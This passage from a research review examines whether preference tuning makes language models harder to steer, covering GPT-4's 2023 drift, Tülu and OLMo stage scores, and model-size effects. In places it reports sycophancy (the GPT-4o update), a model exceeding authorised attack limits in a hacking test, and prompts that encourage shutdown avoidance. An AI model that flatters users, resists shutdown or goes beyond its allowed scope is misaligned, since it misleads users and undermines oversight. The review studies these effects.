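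Sorensen and colleagues ran the same comparison on eight ordinary capability datasets, where the examples mainly bring out a skill the model already has. Tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2, so a general decline in learning from examples cannot explain the result. Awkward prompts are also an unlikely explanation, because the researchers tried three formats for each tuned model and kept the best result.

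Tuning sometimes reduced accuracy only slightly. When the models predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, accuracy fell from 42.1% to 40.4% for Gemma 3 12B, from 41.1% to 40.6% for Qwen3 14B and from 41.6% to 39.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. The probabilities changed far more. Tuning made Gemma much too confident in its guesses, and the probability it typically gave to the person's actual answer fell from about 22% to under 2%.

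Sorensen and colleagues' remedy, Spectrum Tuning, trains a base model on long sequences of outputs from a single source, such as one person's survey answers in random order. A description of the task usually comes first. When the model has seen only the description, it does best by spreading its probability over every output that fits, and it learns to narrow its predictions as it sees more examples. They tested the method on multiple-choice tasks from sources not used in training. Spectrum Tuning gave better probabilities than the base model in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. Accuracy matched the base model's in 10 comparisons, improved in 3 and fell in 2.

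So training after the base model need not reduce this kind of steerability, and can slightly improve it. But the remedy replaces the usual chat format with descriptions, inputs and outputs, and it does not show that one model can keep these gains and also be a good assistant. The original comparison used finished releases, so it cannot show which stage of ordinary tuning reduced steerability.

### Scores after each training stage

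A few developers publish scores for the same model after each training stage, so readers can isolate the effect of the preference stage. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) does this for a model with 405 billion parameters, and *Olmo 3* (2025) and *OLMoE* (2024) do it for smaller ones. All three used DPO as the preference stage.

Most of the scores come from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. IFBench is a harder test of the same kind, with less familiar constraints. The scores in the table are percentages, and a dash means the comparison has no score for that stage.

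| Model | Test | Base | Supervised | After DPO | Final stage | Change from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 405B | IFEval | – | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 | +2.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | IFEval | – | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 | −0.4 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | IFBench | – | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 | +6.6 |
| OLMoE | IFEval | 16.6 | 43.3 | 48.1 | – | +4.8 |
| OLMo 7B | IFEval | 19.6 | 39.7 | 37.9 | – | −1.8 |
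| OLMo 1B | IFEval | 20.5 | 26.1 | 24.2 | – | −1.9 |

DPO raised adherence in three rows and lowered it in three, but the gains were larger than the losses. IFEval has only about 540 prompts, so chance could account for a change of a point or two. The gain on IFBench is the most informative because the supervised Olmo model had plenty of room to improve there, while it already scored near 88% on IFEval.

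Supervised fine-tuning produced most of the gain in the models that have a base score. It accounts for 26.7 of the 31.5 points that OLMoE gained, and for more than the whole gain in OLMo 7B and OLMo 1B, whose scores then fell. Chat models follow instructions far better than base models, which is a common argument for preference tuning. These results weaken that argument, because much of the improvement may come from supervised fine-tuning, before preference tuning begins.

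The fall in OLMo 7B probably isn't a specific loss of steerability. After DPO, its score on a test of school mathematics also dropped from 25.0 to 9.0, and its score on hard reasoning tasks fell from 35.7 to 16.6. The model may therefore fail instructions because it has become less capable. Yet its win rate on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges which of two answers is better, rose from 70.9% to 83.5%.

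Tülu 3 shows the same gap between popularity and adherence, though both improved. DPO raised its win rate on the newer AlpacaEval 2 from 30.4% to 49.8%, but added only 2.6 points on IFEval. Even that small gain came with training data that included comparisons Lambert and colleagues built specifically for following precise instructions. The last stage of their recipe also rewards answers that a program can verify. A developer who left such data out could well see a different result.

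One small test of OLMo 3 7B fits the critics' view. In *AntiPaSTO*, Clark (2026) found the model harder to steer after DPO than after supervised fine-tuning. But his method alters the model's internal activations, which a user cannot do by writing a prompt. On a scale up to 100, the score fell from 1.8 to 0.6 in one version and from 4.2 to 1.2 in another. The second version's score then rose to 6.4 after further training. Both drops are smaller than the 5 to 7 points by which Clark reports results typically vary between repeated runs, so the test is weak evidence at most.

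### Format rules, tastes and disfavoured views

These findings would fit together if tuning made models better at following checkable format rules but worse at adopting unfamiliar tastes or disfavoured viewpoints. Each part has some support. The stage scores, which mostly concern format, show modest gains. Sorensen and colleagues found losses on individual tastes, and Dierking and colleagues found losses on viewpoints that the training had pushed against.

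But the division is too simple to fit the gains Liu and colleagues found on unusual opinions, or the fact that InstructGPT readily writes toxic text when asked.

What the training rewarded explains more about steerability than the type of request does. Dierking and colleagues rewarded one side of each question and never rewarded a model for switching sides on request. InstructGPT's labellers, by contrast, could reward compliance even when the content was unpleasant. Liu and colleagues tested Tülu 2, whose general-purpose preference data probably contained little that penalised answering as a hawkish liberal, but gave the model plenty of practice in following prompts. Tuning does not necessarily discourage an opinion just because few people hold it.

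By the same reasoning, tuning can disfavour a format. If annotators keep choosing long answers with bullet points, and few of their prompts ask for anything else, the model may become less likely to write one plain paragraph when asked. Developers can easily measure that loss and add training data to correct it, as the Tülu 3 recipe does for precise instructions. They are less likely to notice that a model has become worse at arguing for a view or copying a dry sense of humour, because no simple program can check the answer. Format rules may hold up better partly because they are easier to check.

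The examples-based losses need a separate, or at least a looser, explanation, because a person's survey answers are not something that annotators disliked. A likelier cause, suggested by Sorensen and colleagues, is too much training on tasks with a single right answer. Such training may teach the model to settle on one answer too early, when predicting a stranger's tastes requires keeping several possibilities open. Spectrum Tuning works by training in the opposite direction, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

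On this evidence, preference tuning can reduce steerability but does not have to, and its usual effect on following format rules looks slightly positive. It is still unclear whether tuning on ordinary, mixed preference data makes models less likely to follow requests that the data discouraged. Lambert and colleagues have released the supervised and DPO versions of Tülu 3 at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, so anyone with enough computing power could test both versions on the same discouraged requests. If the DPO versions followed those requests less often but kept to word limits equally well, that would be much stronger evidence for the critics than the one-sided experiments.

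## What comparisons of deployed versions show

The best-known evidence that a commercial chat model became harder to steer comes from a 2023 study that gave the same prompts to two versions of GPT‑4. The newer version ignored instructions the older one had followed. Capital letters and code formatting accounted for part of this drop in instruction following, but part of it was real. OpenAI's published scores for following instructions rose over the next two years, with some dips.

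### GPT‑4 in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June snapshots of GPT‑4 and GPT‑3.5, the two models then behind ChatGPT. They sent every prompt through OpenAI's API, with the default system prompt and a setting that makes answers nearly repeatable.

Some of the prompts tested little except whether the model followed instructions. Some of these used the abstracts of 200 recent research papers and required a yes or no in square brackets. Others combined a sensitive question with an instruction not to say "sorry" or "as an AI model". Prompts for other tasks also included instructions, such as to return only the code. The table gives the results for GPT‑4.

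| Test | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Gives yes or no in square brackets, as asked | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Avoids "sorry" and "as an AI model", as asked | 74% | 19% |
| Picks an option in an opinion survey, as asked | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Code passes its tests exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Same code passes once the text around it is removed | 52% | 70% |
| Correct answers when running a search agent | 1.2% | 37.8% |

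GPT‑4 also stopped responding to "think step by step", a standard request for written reasoning. When the researchers added this phrase to questions about whether a number was prime, the average reply shrank from 638 characters in March to about 4 in June, only enough for the answer. The phrase raised accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% in March but made no real difference in June (51.0% without it and 51.1% with it). The pattern was the same on a counting problem, where the phrase added 56.6 percentage points to accuracy in March and 3.2 in June.

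GPT‑4's adherence fell more between versions for combined instructions than for single ones. Chen and colleagues had the model edit the first sentences of papers by adding a comma to each word, removing quotation marks or capitalising every letter. Adherence to each instruction alone changed by no more than four points. Adherence fell by 24 points when the model had to add commas and remove quotation marks together, and by 9.2 points when it had to add commas and capitalise every letter. If the model's mistakes on the instructions in each pair had been independent, the combined scores would have moved by only a few points.

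GPT‑3.5 showed no consistent trend. Its scores on the single instructions changed little, with some rising and others falling. "Think step by step" did not improve its score on prime numbers in March, but raised it by almost 16 points in June.

### What the failures consisted of

The study's most dramatic figure reflects its least serious problem. In June, GPT‑4 put its yes or no in square brackets but kept capitalizing the word, writing "[Yes]" instead of "[yes]", and the scoring counted that as a failure. A check that ignored capitalization would probably have passed most of those answers. The change could break a program that expected "[yes]", but few people reading the reply would have felt that the model had ignored the instruction.

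The code result is similar, though here the model did disobey a plain instruction to return only code. The June version wrapped its programs in the marks that chat windows use to display code in a box, so the online judge that ran the programs rejected them. With the extra text removed, 70% of the June programs passed, against 52% in March, so GPT‑4 had become better at programming even though it followed the instruction less well.

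The June version did better with one strict format. The search agent in the last row of the table searches Wikipedia, and its software can read the model's replies only if they follow a set pattern. In one published example, the March version found the right answer but wrote it in the wrong form, so the agent returned an error. Chen and colleagues attribute some of the rise from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June to the older model's failures to follow formatting instructions.

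The "sorry" test is better evidence of lost steerability, because the model kept to its habit after the user asked it not to. More refusals cannot account for most of the change. On the same sensitive questions without that instruction, GPT‑4 gave direct answers 21% of the time in March and 5% in June, a fall of 16 points, while adherence to the request fell by 55 points. A model can also refuse without apologising, as the March version often did. Whether GPT‑4 answers a dangerous question may be OpenAI's decision, but the user could reasonably expect to control the wording of a refusal.

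The opinion survey is harder to classify. The prompt told the model to pick the best single option, but the June version often replied that, as an AI, it had no personal opinions. If OpenAI intended that reply, it had deliberately taken a choice away from the user. If not, the model had become worse at following instructions.

### Capability and behaviour

The study spread quickly in July 2023 as proof that GPT‑4 was getting worse. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that readers, and to some extent the researchers, had confused capability with behaviour. A model's capability is what it can do, and comes mostly from the long and expensive first stage of training. Its behaviour is what it does in response to a particular prompt, and developers change that regularly through fine-tuning. We should therefore expect capability to stay about the same between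 updates and behaviour to change a lot.

Narayanan and Kapoor were criticising the paper's first version, which tested whether code ran as delivered but not whether it was correct. All 500 numbers in the mathematics test were prime, so a model that always said "prime" would have scored 100%. When they tried 500 numbers that were not prime, they found that neither version of GPT‑4 was really checking: the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime".

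Chen and colleagues then revised the paper, adding 500 composite numbers and the figures for cleaned-up code. The March version scored 84% on the new mix of numbers. The two results are less contradictory than they look because the tests used different kinds of composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the range 1,000 to 20,000, where more than half are even and so easy to spot. Narayanan and Kapoor had used only products of two primes with no factor below 30. The March version could evidently recognise the easy composites but was guessing on the hard ones.

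This argument about arithmetic is irrelevant to steerability, though. Steerability is a matter of behaviour, so a model can lose it while keeping its capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves reproduced the June version's failure to think step by step when asked. They also wrote that it is "little comfort to a frustrated ChatGPT user" to hear that new prompts can still elicit the old abilities.

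In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor summed up the episode by saying that getting at the model's abilities now took slightly different prompts. They also asked whether such tests measure "something intrinsic to the model" or an artefact of the prompt. The same question applies to the brackets. If adding "in lower case" would have brought the score back up, the user had lost a little convenience but no real control. The loss was serious if no wording would have stopped the apologies. The published scores come from fixed wordings, so they cannot be used to tell which case applies.

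James Zou, who co-wrote the study, was also more cautious than the headlines. He told Scientific American that "it's very difficult to say, in general" whether the models were improving (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*).

### What the replay leaves open

Both versions received identical prompts through the API, so changes in ChatGPT's users, memory or system prompt cannot explain the differences. The brackets, the apologies and the missing reasoning steps came from some change in the model itself.

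But we cannot tell from the comparison which part of the training was responsible, because OpenAI did not publish what it did between March and June. Labellers who liked neatly displayed code could have taught GPT‑4 to add the formatting marks, and it could then have added them even when prompts asked for bare code, as the spillover argument predicts. Supervised examples written for the chat window would have had the same effect. Safety training could explain the apologies.

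Two of the findings fit poorly with the simple explanation that preference tuning reduces steerability. Labellers tend to reward thorough answers, so one would not expect tuning on their preferences to cut answer length from 638 characters to 4. GPT‑3.5, which the same company updated over the same months, also did not decline in the same way. Two snapshots three months apart cannot establish a trend, but unlike forum complaints, they do show that one update made one model worse at following several plain instructions.

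### The GPT‑4o update of April 2025

The link to human feedback is clearer in the sycophantic GPT‑4o update, for which OpenAI had added users' ratings to the training signal. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had meant the update to improve the model's default personality but had given too much weight to short-term feedback. A few days later, it added that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

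OpenAI's tests did not catch the model's sycophancy. The new version did well in standard evaluations and in an A/B test, where the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Expert testers who tried the model by hand did not explicitly flag sycophancy, because some were more concerned about the change in tone and style, though some said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI also had no launch test that measured sycophancy. It gave the evaluation and A/B results more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the new version. It later called this the wrong decision and said that it would treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

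This is good evidence that feedback from users can change a model's default behaviour, and that a version people rate highly can still be worse. It does not show a loss of steerability, because the problem was that GPT‑4o flattered people who had not asked for it. To test whether it had become harder to steer, one could give the old and new versions the same weak business plan, ask both for harsh criticism, and compare the replies. Neither of OpenAI's accounts reports such a test, and outsiders had only a few days to run one. OpenAI told users they could change the behaviour with custom instructions, which assumes that the instructions still worked.

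### A worse default that one instruction corrected

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did ask models for the missing behaviour in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*. They compared 49 models released over 24 months on conversations about grief, loneliness and similar troubles. Another model played the person seeking support, and an AI judge scored each reply from 1 to 10 on several qualities, including restraint in giving advice. People in distress often want someone to listen before they want a plan.

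Huang and colleagues found that the score for restraint fell by 2.44 points from GPT‑4.1 to GPT‑5, the only fall among the six most recent version changes they examined. The average over all nine qualities fell by just 0.32, which almost completely hid the drop in restraint. When they told GPT‑5 to listen and not to solve the problem, its restraint score rose by 3.46 points, to above GPT‑4.1's default score.

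GPT‑5 was worse at this by default, but users could get what they wanted by asking for it. The comparison uses GPT‑4.1 without the instruction, so the result shows that GPT‑5 could still be steered on this point, not that it was easier to steer than GPT‑4.1. The scores come from an AI judge whose ratings agree only loosely with people's, although Huang and colleagues found the same main pattern with judges from other model families.

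### OpenAI's scores from GPT‑4o to GPT‑5

Developers sometimes publish scores for several of their models on the same instruction-following tests. The figures below come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.1 in the API* (2025) and *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* (2025). GPT‑4.1 has the same scores in both announcements on the tests they share, which suggests OpenAI did not change those tests in between. Models marked with an asterisk reason before they answer, and OpenAI ran them with reasoning set to high. A dash means neither announcement gives a score.

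| Model | OpenAI's hard test | MultiChallenge | COLLIE | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑4o (November 2024) | 29.2% | 39.9% | 50.2% | 81.0% |
| o1* | 51.3% | 52.9% | 95.3% | 92.2% |
| GPT‑4.5 | 54.0% | 50.1% | 72.3% | 88.2% |
| GPT‑4.1 | 49.1% | 46.2% | 65.8% | 87.4% |
| o3* | 47.4% | 60.4% | 98.4% | – |
| GPT‑5* | 64.0% | 69.6% | 99.0% | – |

OpenAI built the hard test from developers' feedback. It includes instructions to avoid something ("Don't ask the user to contact support"), to follow steps in order, or to say it doesn't know when the information is missing. MultiChallenge measures whether a model correctly uses what a user said earlier in a conversation, and COLLIE measures whether it can write text that meets several constraints.

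Overall, these results contradict the claim that OpenAI's models became steadily worse at following instructions. GPT‑5 scored more than twice as high as GPT‑4o on the hard test and nearly twice as high on COLLIE.

Scores did not rise with every release. GPT‑4.1 scored between 0.8 and 6.5 points lower than GPT‑4.5 on all four tests. When OpenAI launched GPT‑4.1, it announced that it would switch off GPT‑4.5 in the API three months later, and recommended the new model as similar or better on many key abilities at much lower cost. A developer who followed this advice could well have noticed more ignored instructions. From o1 to o3, the score on the hard test fell from 51.3% to 47.4%, while scores on the other two tests rose. OpenAI does not say how many prompts the hard test has, so chance may explain a gap of that size.

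Much of the overall gain probably comes from reasoning. On COLLIE, o1 scored 95.3%, while GPT‑4.5, which answers directly, scored 72.3%. A model that drafts, counts and corrects before it replies has an advantage at hitting an exact length. The gain is therefore weak evidence about preference tuning, which could have lowered adherence while reasoning more than offset the loss.

The GPT‑5 scores in the table are for the reasoning model. ChatGPT also had a version of GPT‑5 that answered without reasoning, which OpenAI notes was a different model even from the API's GPT‑5 at its minimal reasoning setting. Someone who asked ChatGPT for a quick reply in August 2025 may therefore have been using a model that isn't in the table.

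The measured difference between versions also depends on the grader. MultiChallenge uses a language model to grade answers. GPT‑4.1 scored 10.5 points higher than GPT‑4o with the usual grader, which is GPT‑4o itself. With o3‑mini as the grader, which OpenAI found more accurate, both models scored higher and the gap was 6.3 points.

Still, these are fixed tests with published results, so they are better evidence than a launch slogan. Their main weakness for this question is that, judging by their descriptions, they include almost nothing like a request for a harsh tone, an unpopular argument or an odd style, which is where critics of preference tuning expect losses.

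### GPT‑5.1 and the em dash

When OpenAI released GPT‑5.1 in November 2025, it advertised the new models as better at following custom instructions. The launch post gives no score for this, only a demonstration with six-word replies.

In *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* (2025), Fidji Simo, then in charge of OpenAI's products, acknowledged that custom instructions "didn't always work the way they should". A user might have told ChatGPT not to use em dashes and found them in the next reply, or set up a personality that faded as the conversation went on. Simo promised that GPT‑5.1 would keep following such instructions over many turns.

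Em dashes illustrate what critics of preference tuning have in mind. Chat models use them so often that many readers take them as a sign of machine writing, and the habit was so strong that models kept using them even when users asked them not to, a harmless request that is easy to check. But the problem is a poor guide to steerability in general, because it was so famous that OpenAI may have fixed it alone. *GPT 5.1 Follows Custom Instructions and Glazes* (Mowshowitz, 2025) collects reactions to the fix. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a "small-but-happy win". The writer Gwern asked whether OpenAI had solved the underlying problem with RLHF and chatbot personalities or had only patched its most visible symptom.

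One could test this by having a user's saved instructions prohibit habits that nobody had complained to Altman about, such as using colons or ending replies with an offer of more help. The fix was general if GPT‑5.1 drops these habits too, and specific to dashes if it doesn't.

The user reports that Mowshowitz gathered are mixed. One user said that GPT‑5.1 now obeyed an instruction not to act as an echo chamber, which earlier versions had ignored, and Mowshowitz found the improvement real in his own use so far. Another chose the "Efficient" preset, which OpenAI describes as concise and plain, but got a reply that began with "good question" and had to add custom instructions to deal with it. A third saw fewer em dashes but many more colons, which suggests that the model had replaced one mannerism with another. She doesn't mention having asked for fewer colons, so her complaint is about the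 model's default style.

Several people also found GPT‑5.1 more flattering than GPT‑5. This is compatible with the reports of better adherence, because a model's default tone and its adherence to instructions can change independently. OpenAI had made the default warmer and, if the reports are right, easier to override, though a user who never opens the settings would notice only the flattery.

Even if adherence did improve, the cause is uncertain. Simo wrote that OpenAI trained the GPT‑5.1 chat models with the same methods as its reasoning models, so the improvement may be due more to those methods than to any change in how OpenAI handled preferences.

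### From GPT‑5.1 to GPT‑6

For GPT‑6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, the evidence on adherence to instructions is again a statement rather than a measurement. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, calls the model "stronger at general instruction following" than its predecessors but gives no figure. The launch post, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), has long tables of results, but none from a test of instruction-following. It does say that earlier models sometimes mistook a mid-task correction for a new goal and forgot the original constraints, and that Astra does this less.

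In a related fixed test from the post, OpenAI gave the models a difficult or impossible hacking task and limited which systems they could attack. GPT‑5.6 Sol, tested without its deployment safeguards, went beyond the limit in 48% of cases, and GPT‑6 Astra never did. Staying within the limit is part of following instructions, but this limit protects other people's computers, so a model that always respects it could still ignore a user's preference for paragraphs over bullet points.

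That failure is a real possibility. OpenAI says that Astra tends towards detailed answers full of lists and tables, and suggests a prompt of several sentences for developers who prefer prose. The default has drifted towards heavy formatting, and OpenAI's remedy is again to prompt for something else. A steerability score would measure how reliably such prompts work.

Better adherence to instructions can also produce complaints. The guide warns that Astra is more sensitive to instructions in files a developer has left in place, and that unclear or conflicting ones may make it stop work early. OpenAI had earlier relayed testers' remarks that GPT‑4.1 could be more literal than GPT‑4o. Microsoft's *Understand model changes in GPT 5.1+* tells developers that GPT‑5.1 is more explicit about following instructions precisely than GPT‑5.0, and shows them how to adapt their prompts. An old prompt may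 contain a harmful instruction that the previous model ignored, so users see the product get worse when a new model follows it.

These scores and statements all concern OpenAI's models, so they say nothing either way about Claude or Gemini.

### One name, several models

A comparison of "GPT‑5" with "GPT‑5.1" can depend on when each was tested, because behaviour under one model name can change substantially. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) counted good behaviours, such as pushback, and bad ones, such as sycophancy, in test conversations with several chatbots. When GPT‑5 was tested through the API in August 2025, bad behaviours were about ten times as common as good ones. In the same tests in October, good behaviours were more common by a similar ratio.

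OpenAI's own safety figures support the same conclusion. From them, Mowshowitz concluded that between 15 August and 3 October the company made major changes to how GPT‑5 handled potentially unsafe situations, and that these were much bigger than the changes from GPT‑5 to GPT‑5.1. Whether GPT‑5.1 looks like progress may therefore depend on which month's GPT‑5 it is compared with. Both findings are about default behavior, but the same problem applies to measuring adherence.

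Dated snapshots are supposed to stay fixed, but they may not always do so. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment that used the August 2024 snapshot of GPT‑4o to evaluate AI agents. The researchers ran it eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June, with the same procedure and snapshot name. Their main measure averaged 1.18 in May and was exactly zero in every June run. They conclude that OpenAI must have changed the model without saying so. They may be right, but a software fault could also produce eight exact zeros, and this is a single case.

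Even in a fair comparison of two stable versions, averages can hide changes in individual answers. Chen and colleagues found that GPT‑4's accuracy on a medical licensing exam fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. As many as 8% of the questions could have gone from right to wrong while 4% went from wrong to right. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) looked for such losses in six families of models that judged whether a document answers a search query. Newer versions got some items wrong that their predecessors had got right. This happened far more often with one standard prompt than with another that spelled out the grading rules.

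These losses are in accuracy, but the same can happen with instructions. A new version can follow more instructions overall and still stop following one that a user relies on. Reverting to the old version doesn't always help. In the same study, reverting a successful upgrade could lose substantially more items than the upgrade itself had lost.

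## Whether the loss grows with model size

A later version of a chat model is not necessarily larger. The Swiss AI Initiative released version 1.0 of its open Apertus model with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a new version in the same two sizes. Comparing 1.0 with 1.5 at 8 billion parameters shows the effect of a new version, while comparing the two sizes of 1.5 comes closer to showing the effect of size. OpenAI has not published the sizes of GPT‑4o or GPT‑5, so comparing their scores cannot show whether the loss grows with size.

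It is also easy to confuse how steerable large models are with how much steerability they lose in tuning. Suppose preference tuning lowers a small model's adherence from 60% to 58% and a large model's from 90% to 80%. The large model is still much easier to steer, but it has lost five times as many points. Testing whether the loss grows with model size therefore requires scores from before and after tuning at each size.

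### Why size could matter in either direction

The exact solution to the tuning objective has no term for model size. If two models of different sizes learn from the same rewards with the same $\beta$, tuning should change their odds of giving the requested answer by the same factor. Any effect of size has to come from different rewards or from real training not reaching the exact solution.

A larger model may fit the reward more closely and so lose more steerability. A small model may never get near the exact solution, which limits the damage from a reward that favours the default over the request. Shapira and colleagues also showed that whether tuning amplifies sycophancy depends on how common sycophancy is among the starting model's high-reward answers. That frequency may vary with model size.

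Larger models might also have stronger habits. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) and *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) both split a model's reaction to a user's false claim into a lead, which is how strongly the model favours its own answer beforehand, and a push, which is how far the claim shifts it. The model adopts the false answer only if the push exceeds the lead. The same should apply to a request for a harsh review, which works only if its push is stronger than the model's habit of being kind.

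Yao and colleagues found that post-training multiplied the lead on factual questions by between 2 and 20, depending on the model and the dataset, and that this multiplier persisted in models of up to 72 billion parameters. De Marez and colleagues, whose smallest model had 0.3 billion parameters, found that the lead grew 2.7 times as much with size in tuned models as in base models. Neither study tested requests, but if habits of style strengthen in the same way and the effect of requests does not grow to match, larger tuned models will be harder to steer.

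The loss could instead shrink as models grow. A larger model is better at working out what a request means, so it should have fewer "can't" failures. It should also be better at telling a neutral prompt from one that asks for something unusual, which should reduce spillover, since spillover depends on the model treating the two alike.

### Perez and colleagues on sycophancy

The idea that larger models behave worse in this respect comes largely from *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022). Perez and colleagues gave Anthropic's models, the largest with 52 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions about politics, philosophy and research on language technology. Before each question, the user gave an introduction that revealed their view. Larger models chose the answer that matched the user's view more often. Perez and colleagues also tested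 models after different amounts of RLHF.

The paper's figures mostly support readers who see in the graph an effect of model size but no clear trend from RLHF. At 52 billion parameters, the pretrained model was less sycophantic than the versions with RLHF, but sycophancy among those versions did not consistently rise or fall with more training. At 22 billion, sycophancy if anything fell as RLHF continued. Perez and colleagues called sycophancy "similar for models trained with various numbers of RL steps, including 0". Many other readers took the results as evidence that RLHF causes sycophancy, and *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) cites them that way.

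The effect of size also differs between models. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* reports that sycophancy in Google's PaLM models rose by 19.8% from 8 to 62 billion parameters and by another 10.0% from 62 to 540 billion. Instruction tuning raised it at every size. But Yao and colleagues also cite a rerun of one of the Perez tests on OpenAI's base models, which found little or no sycophancy.

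Part of the disagreement comes from using "sycophancy" for two behaviours. Yao and colleagues tested 13 open checkpoints from five model families, mostly at 7 or 8 billion parameters. Every base model already showed the first behaviour, shifting towards a claim placed in the prompt, which is close to what Perez and colleagues measured. The second, giving up a correct answer when the user replies "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", came mostly from post-training. The effect of preference tuning on this second behaviour varied, with DPO reducing it in Tülu 3 and increasing it in OLMo 2. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) likewise found that some forms of sycophancy grew during Claude 2's reinforcement learning but were present when it began.

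Sycophancy is only indirect evidence about steerability, because a user who mentions her politics has not asked the model to agree with her. A larger model may agree more often because it infers more from the prompt, which should also help it follow requests. Or it may mistake opinions for instructions, as *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* suggests. In both cases, a more sycophantic model could be easier to steer.

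On factual questions, tuned models show the opposite trend. De Marez and colleagues tested 56 open models of up to 32 billion parameters under 13 kinds of prompt, including an expert's endorsement of the wrong answer and a bribe. Larger tuned models gave in less often. In 17 of 23 pairs matched for family and size, the tuned model also withstood its most damaging kind of pressure better than the base model did, and five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer. This firmness helps accuracy but would reduce steerability if it also made models resist legitimate requests. However, models may respond quite differently to a false claim about a fact than to an instruction about style.

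### Steering and adherence within a model family

Direct tests mostly find larger models easier to steer. *CLASH* (2025), a benchmark of high-stakes dilemmas, found that larger models were significantly easier to steer between values overall, while smaller ones were more likely to be steerable mainly towards one side. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compared prompts favouring government power with prompts favouring individual rights, and found broadly similar patterns across model sizes within the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Mistral families.

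Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, comes closer to the comparison needed because he tested base and tuned versions of Qwen3 at two sizes. He added a short text to each prompt that either encouraged or forbade behaviour such as avoiding shutdown, and measured how much the rate of that behaviour differed between the two. At 4 billion parameters, the difference was 42 percentage points in the base model and 68 in the instruction-tuned model. At 30 billion, it was 35 and 79. Post-training therefore increased steerability, and did so more in the larger model (by 44 points, compared with about 25 in the smaller one).

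Even encouragement to misbehave worked better on the tuned models, though safety training presumably discourages misbehavior. But the test has only 76 scenarios, the base models' scores exclude their nonsensical answers, and the comparison covers all of post-training rather than preference tuning alone.

*Apertus 1.5* measures the effect of the preference stage separately. At 8 billion parameters, that stage raised the score on IFEval from 85.8% to 89.6% and on Multi-IF, which tests instructions over several turns, from 83.0% to 84.5%. At 70 billion, both scores changed by no more than one point, even though answers nearly doubled in length. So the larger model gained less, but any loss was small.

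The difference may have little to do with size, because the two models were trained differently. The smaller model received only online DPO, in which a judge compares answers the model generates during training. When the developers tried this alone on the larger model, its answers became short and brittle, so they ran DPO on a fixed set of comparisons before online DPO. The judge was another language model, so the results reflect its preferences rather than people's.

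The best source for a longer series of sizes is Fu, Gu and colleagues' *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025). They tested 23 models that reason before answering. Their benchmark, MathIF, has 420 mathematics problems, from primary-school exercises to competition questions, each with one to three instructions that a program can check, such as using no commas or answering in Chinese. The table shows how often the models in two families followed every instruction in a prompt.

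| Parameters | Qwen3 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 27.9% | – |
| 1.5 or 1.7 billion | 30.2% | 17.1% |
| 4 billion | 44.1% | – |
| 7 or 8 billion | 37.9% | 26.4% |
| 14 billion | 50.7% | 39.3% |
| 32 billion | 43.8% | 42.6% |

Adherence rises with every increase in size in the DeepSeek series, which received only supervised fine-tuning. It also rises with size in Qwen3, though unevenly. With 420 problems, chance could move any one score by four or five points. Larger models tend to follow more instructions, but only finished models were scored, so these results can't show whether tuning reduced adherence more in the larger ones.

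### Reinforcement learning on checkable problems

Fu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 models of two sizes to solve mathematics problems by imitating another model's worked solutions, by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, or by both in turn. The figures are again the share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction.

| Starting model | Before | Imitation | Imitation, then reinforcement | Reinforcement alone |
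|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 10.0% | 7.9% | 7.9% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.0% | 7.9% | 7.6% | 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 9.3% | 7.9% | 7.1% | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 9.8% | 8.1% | 8.6% | 7.9% |

Imitation lowered the general-purpose 7B model's score by 8.1 points and the smaller general-purpose model's by 2.1, but the two mathematics models lost nearly the same amount, 1.7 and 1.4 points. All four ended up close to 8%, so the general-purpose 7B model may have lost more only because it started with a higher score.

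Longer reasoning seems to be part of the cause. In a separate experiment, reinforcement learning with answers capped at 1,000 tokens raised a small model's adherence from 17.1% to 19.1%, while a cap of 8,000 lowered it to 14.3%. Fu and colleagues suspect that long reasoning puts too much text between the instruction and the answer. When they repeated the instruction at the end of Qwen3-32B's reasoning, adherence rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, though correct answers fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. Models follow instructions about the reasoning itself even less often. In *ReasonIF* (2025), the best open model tested followed them less than 25% of the time.

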